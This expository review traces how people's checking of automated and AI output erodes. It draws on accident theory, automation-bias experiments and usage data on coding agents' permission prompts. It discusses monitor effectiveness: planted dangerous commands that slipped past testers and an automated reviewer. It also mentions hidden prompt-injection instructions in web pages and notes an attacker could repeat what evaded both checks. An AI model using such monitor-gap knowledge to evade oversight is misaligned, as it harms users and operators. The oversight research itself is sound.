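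Rasmussen found this kind of interaction behind the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, which killed 193 people. People in different parts of the shipping company had, at different times, tried to make their own part of the operation cheaper. Their choices affected cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and the crew's working patterns. None of them could easily have seen from where they worked how these choices combined.

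In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook used the term *practical drift* for the gradual movement of people's practice away from the written rules. Snook studied an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over about three years, the units in the operation had gradually adapted the rules to their own work. For example, helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before fighters had searched it, and stayed on a different radio frequency. These habits caused little trouble while the units seldom depended on one another. When they suddenly had to, people acted as though everyone else was still following the written rules.

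In both accounts, the working standard can move while the written standard stays the same. Neither account requires a deadline to start the drift, so a gradual fall in checking is weak evidence that urgency caused it. Not every gap between the manual and daily practice counts as erosion, because many departures from the rules are sensible given the workload. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly.

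Like Vaughan's account of NASA, these theories rest largely on reconstructions of disasters, so they offer little evidence about workplaces that drifted from their procedures and later returned to them.

### What tightens a standard again

A serious accident can lead people to tighten a standard quickly. If the insurer traced a badly underpaid claim to an unchecked summary, a manager could restore the 1% limit the same day, whereas the slower team in the worked example would need years. But someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the missed check, and the stricter standard may not last, as NASA's history after Challenger suggests. Rasmussen likewise thought that campaigns for a better safety culture can offset the pressure to cut costs only for as long as someone keeps them going.

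A bad early experience can have a lasting effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a story, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one. People who overrate an option keep choosing it, and the results correct them, but people who underrate it avoid it and never discover their mistake. Those who avoid it may look averse to risk or unwilling to change when they have only learned from incomplete information.

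Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when people choose a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability also end up underestimating such an option. A company that gave up on an AI tool after a few bad weeks may therefore still avoid it after the tool has improved, even if no one reasoned badly.

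Whether the hot stove effect protects against lax standards depends on how people find out about errors. If 100 teams try a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, and each team carefully checks its first ten outputs, about seven teams on average will find three or more errors. If those teams abandon the tool, they go on believing that it is wrong about a third of the time, which is the usual form of the effect.

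But about 35 of the teams find no errors. If they keep using the tool and stop checking it, they will go on believing that it is almost always right, and nothing will correct them. The same process would then leave far more teams too trusting than too cautious. In Denrell and March's theory, choosing an option reveals how good it is, but using an AI tool may reveal very little unless somebody checks the output. The original effect should hold better where mistakes are obvious without checking, for instance when code fails to run.

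### What would show a ratchet in AI use

A year-long decline in checking would not be enough evidence of a ratchet, because people may also check less as they gain experience with a tool. A better study would follow the same teams before, during and after a busy period, alongside similar teams without one. Researchers would have to measure pressure separately from checking, perhaps by counting the tasks waiting. If there is a ratchet, the difference in checking between the two groups should take longer to shrink than it took to grow.

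The study would also have to continue well after the pressure ends. In the worked example, the two teams accept about 3.8% and 3.4% after one calm month, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. After six months, they accept 3.2% and 1.8%.

Researchers can estimate a team's acceptance threshold from which outputs it checks, if the tool gives an accurate chance of error for each one. If in January a team checks every output with more than a 1% chance of error, and in September only those above 4%, its working standard has loosened. Comparing outputs with similar stakes would help rule out a change in the team's work as the explanation.

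Someone other than the operators would need to audit a random sample of outputs throughout, separately for each version of the tool. Otherwise, a fall in reported errors could mean either that the tool had improved or that fewer people were checking for them.

Measures expressed as shares of a total can mislead. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals in software operations take this form, and that common anomaly-detection methods can confuse safe trade-offs in such data with growing risk. Shares can also hide a reduction in checking. Suppose a report used to take 50 minutes to write and 10 to check, and with an AI tool it takes 10 minutes to write and 5 to check. The share of time spent on checking has doubled from 17% to 33%, although the reviewer spends half as long on it. Krasnovsky also notes that software changes so often that a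 monitoring scheme can go out of date before a rare failure tests it.

The records should also include staffing, because two teams with the same pattern of checking may need different remedies. If a team skips checks because it is still two people short, it needs more people. If it has time for the checks and still skips them, its members have come to see skipping them as normal, and hiring more people may not change that.

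## Do people under time pressure check automated advice less?

People under time pressure often check automated advice less, but following it more closely isn't always a mistake. People judge less well on their own when they are hurried, so good advice is more valuable to them, and they have less time to check it. Experiments therefore have to separate people who have good reason to trust the advice from people who have just stopped checking it.

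### When people stop looking

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a task with no deadline. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people through four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were much worse at noticing the malfunctions the system missed than those with a changing rate.

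When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and variations in the system's reliability made no difference. So people could see the failures when they had time to look. In the checking formula, steering and managing fuel act much like a deadline, because they make it harder to spare a glance at the gauges.

People who use automated advice make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found both in a simulated flight task. People with a good but imperfect aid did worse than people without one, and some followed the aid even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. At the insurer, a summary that leaves out an allergy can lead to an error of omission, and one that gives the wrong date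 of injury can lead to an error of commission. A hurried reviewer who only reads the summary for oddities may notice a strange date but is unlikely to notice a missing allergy.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If attention is the main problem, time pressure should make both worse.

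Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Someone with several things to watch should look only occasionally at one that rarely fails, and will miss some failures even while dividing attention perfectly. If the best schedule is to glance at a gauge every 30 seconds, and each fault shows for ten seconds, a perfect monitor would miss two-thirds of the faults. To show complacency, researchers need to compare how often people look with how often they should, not just count missed faults.

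*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted that comparison for a flight simulation with several tasks. Its model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. That supports the original finding, but it depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

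### Following a good aid, and a bad one

Stephen Rice and David Keller studied the effect of time pressure on people using a highly reliable automated aid in 2009. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply and matched or beat it. Tunstall and Rice then found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller when targets were easy to find.

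Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the aid's reliability as well as the time available. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, which was closer to military work than the other experiments here. They depended more on the aid when they had less time. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

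Some arithmetic shows why a hurried person might be right to defer. Take a yes-or-no question on which a person is right 80% of the time and an aid 95%, with independent errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

aid right, person wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases

aid wrong, person right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases

The aid is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. If hurry cuts the person's accuracy to 65%, the figure rises to 91%. With a mediocre aid that is right 70% of the time, hurry can reverse the best policy even though the aid's accuracy stays the same. The aid is right in only 37% of disagreements with the unhurried person, who should overrule it, but in 56% of disagreements with the hurried one, who should defer to it.

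Greater reliance on automated advice under time pressure is hard to interpret, even when it is easy to measure, because it may be the best available response to a deadline that someone else set. People also make more errors of their own under pressure, so results can get worse even if they defer to the advice at exactly the right times.

### Faces that disappear

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 people recruited online. Each judged whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

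The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and helped more at two seconds than at ten. People also changed their answers more often when hurried, on 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. But their first answers were worse when hurried, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. If people changed their answers only after disagreeing with the system, and its errors were independent of theirs, the reported averages imply that they switched in about 45% of disagreements at two seconds and 42% at ten. On this rough estimate, about 60% of the extra switching came from more frequent disagreement and about 40% from greater deference.

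Hua and colleagues also expected hurried people to accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 44% of the initial level at two seconds and 31% at ten, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same general pattern, also without statistical significance.

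Participants could not see the photographs again after the system gave its advice, so they could only compare the advice with what they remembered. Their position was closer to that of a border officer who has already handed back the passport than to that of a reviewer who could open the original medical report but doesn't. The experiment shows how short viewing times affect deference, but it can't show whether people skip checks they could have made.

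At every speed, people with advice were less accurate than the system alone. They would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice, but they would then have caught none of its mistakes. A team's overall accuracy, which many of these experiments report as the main result, can therefore improve even when the human reviewer is failing to catch the system's errors.

### Pathologists against a countdown

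In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Doctors need a good estimate because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can wrongly come back negative. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and often substantially wrong on the rest.

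Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far an expert's final estimate had moved from the first one, compared with how far it remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% scores 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. An expert who keeps the first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's estimate scores 1. The mean reliance score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. If the two estimates start 20 points apart, the countdown moves the expert's final estimate about one percentage point closer to the AI's.

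Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores direction. An expert who moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, would score 0.25. Experts had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so one who never looked at the AI's number would still score above zero through ordinary inconsistency. If a countdown makes estimates more erratic, the score could rise without experts relying more on the AI. A separate statistical analysis that accounts for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This makes a real increase in reliance more likely, but a more erratic first estimate would also lose weight in that analysis, so the result isn't conclusive.

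Even a real increase might have been reasonable. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. When two estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight to put on the AI's is

own error² / (own error² + AI's error²)

If the AI's typical error was also 13.6 points, the best weight was 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it. The ideal increase is therefore about 0.06, the same as the increase in the pathologists' mean reliance. If the AI's typical error was 10 or 20 points, the best weight changes a lot, but the ideal increase is still about 0.05. The close match is partly luck, and the pathologists' errors may not have been independent of the AI's. Still, we would expect people who sensibly allowed for their own haste to increase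 their reliance by about this much.

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, split evenly between hurried and unhurried ones. The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. In another 29 assessments, good advice corrected a wrong judgement.

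In these harmful reversals, the experts' final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases, and the errors in each varied by almost as much as their average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. That fits the 2010 review if experience reduces automation bias without removing it. The countdown was artificial, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with 60 cases to finish can choose to spend longer on some of them, whereas these participants had ten seconds for each image when under time pressure.

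### Checking less without relying more

Other experiments have found no increase in reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 people X-ray images of bags, some containing a gun or a knife. Half the group had ten seconds per bag and the rest had five. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated before the search whether the bag contained a threat. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much they inspected.

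People with five seconds were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those with ten. They also uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon before deciding. People also uncovered less of these bags when they had the automated aid. But the loss of accuracy under time pressure was no different with the aid than without it, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people, although they searched less, depended on the aid more.

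In signal detection terms, sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96 under time pressure. The criterion also shifted, meaning that people needed more evidence before they reported a weapon. The detection rate fell by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4. A deadline can therefore both make people's judgement less accurate and change the standard they apply. But participants had been told that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon", so some of the apparent shift in their standard may reflect unfinished searches.

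Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. In their own study, people also had good reason not to follow the aid more closely, since they were right 88.3% of the time on their own and 86.3% with it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a later study by Rieger and Manzey that found that people relied less on automated advice when time was short.

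In other experiments, good automated support offset some of the harm from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, studied this with a simulated medical task in which people searched images for target letters. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment in which time pressure made people less accurate on their own, but a highly reliable aid reduced that loss. People under time pressure who had the aid also searched the images less, so less checking went along with better results in that experiment.

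Better explanations can also help. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. They made better decisions when the system showed more about how it had reached its advice. Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice both counted as errors, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people relied too much on the system.

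### People who trust too little

These effects add to a widespread tendency to use good aids too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal-detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid, and found that they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. The pathologists, too, seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right.

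In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

Like the hot stove effect, this aversion protects against lax standards only when people see the errors. Time pressure could weaken that protection by causing people to notice fewer mistakes, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

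Rice and colleagues suggested time pressure as a possible remedy for underuse of highly reliable systems, since hurry can push people who trust too little towards the right amount of trust. This would be risky in an ordinary workplace, because a team that adopts a new AI tool often doesn't know its error rate, whereas the researchers in these experiments set the aids' error rates in advance. A deadline that makes people follow a 95% reliable aid more closely could also make them follow a much less reliable one more closely, as the drone experiment suggests.

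### Effort without a deadline

People may accept errors because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

This experiment is far larger than any of the time-pressure experiments above, and it isolates the effort of correcting an error, which matters more under a deadline. Spending five minutes correcting a summary is harder to justify on a busy day. But because the experiment added the effort to correcting, a person could notice an error and still leave it alone. From the outside, that person looks the same as one who never saw the mistake. The difference matters to a team's manager, because a button that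 makes corrections easier would help the first person and do little for the second.

People who like AI may check it less because they believe it makes fewer errors, regardless of how much effort a check takes. A busy team that chose its own tools probably has more enthusiasts than a random sample, so a researcher comparing busy and quiet teams could mistake the effect of enthusiasm for the effect of pressure. Experiments that randomly assign people to work under time pressure avoid this problem, which is their main advantage over records from real workplaces.

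### After the clock stops

*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) tested whether the effect of time pressure lasts. In two sessions, 72 students searched for targets with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only the first or only the second. Students hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. They performed just as well in the second session whether or not the pressure continued.

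This is the pattern a ratchet would produce, since the habit the students learned under pressure outlasted the pressure. But the habit was a good one, because the aid was highly reliable and the students had found that complying with it improved their results. Their standard had loosened on good evidence, so it had not eroded. Pressure had pushed them to try something they might otherwise have avoided, which is almost the reverse of the hot stove effect.

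A harder test would make the aid less reliable between the sessions without telling the students. If the previously hurried students noticed the change as quickly as the others, that would mean they had learned something about the aid and were still checking it. If they kept complying for longer, that would mean the first session had taught them to stop checking.

Laboratory sessions are also short. The face-matching experiment took people 22 minutes on average, and the luggage experiment about an hour. That is long enough to measure how often people follow advice, but not whether a team will come to accept a 4% error rate that it would have refused months earlier. Participants who work alone against a countdown also have no manager moving staff or resetting goals, so these experiments leave out much of what might keep a standard low.

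The two-week gap between the pathologists' two rounds was meant to help them forget the images. Nobody put them under pressure between rounds, and the study ended with the second round.

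## Do people check AI agents less as they gain experience with them?

Coding agents are AI systems that write software by editing files, running commands and testing the results. Many agents stop before an action and show a permission prompt, which the user approves or rejects. Users can also approve everything in advance, or interrupt the agent while it works. The software logs these choices, so researchers can observe part of the standard people apply in practice without asking them to describe it. These logs cover months of use, while laboratory sessions end after an hour or two.

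### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops).

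As people gain experience with AI agents, they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often. The first trend alone suggests that they become less careful, but Anthropic interprets the two together as a change in how they supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

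Both trends could also appear without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic's study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

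Greater use of automatic approval seems unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and people interrupt at one fixed rate in automatically approved sessions and at another in the rest. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions goes from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, which seems too wide a gap. Experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too, such as harder tasks, which Anthropic also suggests. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether people who turn off the prompts watch more closely.

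People who interrupt an agent are paying attention, but not necessarily looking for errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues' respondents likewise stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

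Experience with agents doesn't seem to make people better at finding mistakes either. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes produced code with a defect that the available tests did not reveal. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. On tasks where people fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, so some of the most careful checking could be absent from a log of interruptions.

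Other studies partly support Anthropic's reading. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin their oversight while configuring the agent and planning the work, well before any prompt appears. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice and found a moderate shift towards verification, though one participant recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. Oversight does seem to change form, but the new form could still catch fewer errors than the old one. Logs alone can't settle this, because they don't record which approvals were mistakes.

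### One dangerous command

Testing whether people check an agent's work requires planting an error. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

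The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* gave this reason for checking less, saying the tasks "felt low stakes". But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the prompt's timing was random, those who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The drop could also be temporary fatigue, which the experiment cannot rule out because it did not retest anyone the next day.

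The same post reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. These rates are weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they still exercise some judgement. A plan describes what the agent would build, which is easier to disagree with than a line of code.

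People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 who approved or rejected each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. But they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and seven of these were overreach. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

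Yan's participants were not stricter when they saw fewer prompts. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 81% of them. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Choosing to be asked may not mean that a person intends to refuse, though the comparison is loose because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw.

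### What kind of change is it?

A rise in automatic approval could reflect a better tool, a higher threshold, weaker attention or an open decision to take more risk, as in the insurer's case. There is some evidence that the tool improved. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is roughly the pattern to expect if people had good reason to intervene less, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

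The time that checking takes also matters. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users switch to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Suppose that reading a prompt takes 15 seconds, one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a careful reader spots 80% of those. By the checking formula, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cause the loss of more than about five hours of work. That could justify automatic approval on a disposable copy of a project, but not on a company's only database.

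The value of a check also depends on what the approval prompt shows. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 and automatic approval in 80. Estimating how much riskier automatic approval is would also require knowing how much work ran on it.

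A developer who turns on automatic approval at least does so openly, and the log can record when. But on an employer's system, the developer may have no authority to waive the checks and may be risking someone else's data.

If testers really did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, none of this explains why. The tool had not improved, and nobody had decided to accept more risk. Fifty harmless prompts in a row are also weak evidence that the next is safe, since at 95% confidence they rule out only a danger rate above about 6%. The remaining explanations are that testers needed stronger signs of danger before rejecting a command, or that they were paying less attention.

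The share of harmless commands that testers rejected would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that share was 3% early in the session, and the share of dangerous commands they caught then fell from 17% to 5%. If testers had only come to need more evidence before rejecting a command, wrongful rejections should fall to about 0.5%. If they had stopped reading most prompts, wrongful rejections should fall to about 0.9%. If dangerous commands had become harder for them to recognise, the rate could stay at 3%. Distinguishing 0.5% from 0.9% would take thousands of harmless prompts, but a record of how long each prompt stayed on screen might settle the question sooner.

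### Where is the deadline?

Neither of Anthropic's datasets measures deadline pressure. They can show that checking changes with experience or over a long session, but not that urgency caused the change.

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. Of the 107 who answered, 34% said they had become less careful about permission prompts over time, and 32% said they supervised an agent less after it had worked reliably. On another question, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but the question did not separate these reasons. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything," but still tested the result before releasing it.

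Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly that they did this also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Some employers press their staff to use these tools, which makes it harder to tell whose standard a developer is applying.

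Companies could use data they already have to study whether deadlines lower the standard people apply to AI agents. They log the date of every approval and know when each release was due. If deadlines do lower the standard, people should approve actions faster and interrupt agents less in the week before a release.

### Does a software reviewer lower the standard or restore it?

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated reviewer by default. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped 143, and the automated reviewer also blocked all but six of those. Having the testers check every command alongside it would have raised the total from 937 to 943, leaving 110 that neither caught.

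The old default required a person to approve each action, which works only if the person reads the prompt. Removing that requirement relaxes the written rule, but the software let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did (11% versus 86%). Anthropic also made the change openly and on the basis of new evidence. Replacing prompts that people often don't read with a more effective reviewer restores some of the protection the old rule was supposed to give, so it doesn't count as erosion under the definition used here.

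The answer may be different for someone who does read the prompts. An engineer who knows a production system well might catch more than 89% of the commands that would damage it, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to such systems. A company that dropped this review because the software had done well on ordinary work would be relaxing its standard without evidence about high-stakes changes.

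Using inattentive people as the benchmark is also risky. NASA's reviewers compared new damage to the O-rings with the damage they had last accepted. Similarly, almost any reviewer will look good next to one that misses 86% of dangerous commands. An operator needs to ask how many such commands it can tolerate. Suppose a company's agents run 50,000 commands a week and one in 10,000 is dangerous. About four dangerous commands a week would get past the testers, and about one every two weeks would get past the software. That is a large improvement, but one wiped database every two weeks would still be far too many. The improvement would also disappear if agents were left to work for longer and attempted eight times as many dangerous commands.

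Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent, and its post advertises that business customers who adopted the automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. In its February publication, Anthropic described experienced users as watching actively and not needing to approve every step. In August, it described many users as clicking through prompts out of habit. Both may be true, since a person can ignore the prompts and still watch the results, but both descriptions support showing fewer prompts. An independent group could easily repeat the planted-command test, ideally with developers working on their own projects.

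### Have AI companies normalized deviance?

In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the companies that sell AI systems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he argues that these vendors treat the output of language models as reliable although it is not, especially when an attacker is involved. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, vendors and their customers "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and become less careful or drop human oversight.

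The data on users fit this argument fairly well. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

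Normalization of deviance also requires people to know about the danger they have come to accept. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve carelessly may run into more problems, but ignorance of the risks doesn't explain the habit.

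The case against the vendor is weaker, at least for Anthropic. Its default stayed strict while users loosened their own settings. Before changing the default, it planted dangerous commands as a test and commissioned outside tests, rather than relying on the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far. The sequence still resembles the insurer rewriting its manual to match what the staff already did, but Anthropic measured how badly the old rule was working and tested a replacement.

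Rehberger's point about attackers holds up better in these tests than the point about habit. Calculations from a clean record, including the one above for 50 harmless prompts, are valid only if the chance of trouble stays the same from one command to the next, and an attacker can change that chance at will. Someone who learned what had got past both the testers and the software in those 110 cases could repeat it deliberately.

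## What levels of error have militaries accepted in AI targeting?

Militaries have used computers to help choose targets since at least the 1980s, but they seldom publish how much error they allow. Most of the evidence comes from accident inquiries, journalists' sources and partial accounts of unreleased investigations, so it is weaker than the experiments and usage logs above.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation around them. The organisation matters a great deal in a military, where operators mostly work to standards that others set. A crew that trusts a system because commanders ordered it to has not lowered its own standard.

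### Patriot's automatic mode

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen on board. Hawley (2017) argued in *Patriot Wars* that the Army had trusted the system's automation naively. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's assessment of the accidents.

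A Patriot unit tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The stakes of that task justified a high tolerance for mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it has to tell enemy missiles from friendly aircraft, and early studies by Hawley's team suggested that it could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode.

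In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls. Hawley thinks this success made the Army complacent. It came to rely on automatic mode while cutting crews' training and letting their experience fall. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, without success.

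The first of the 2003 accidents happened two days into the invasion, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired.

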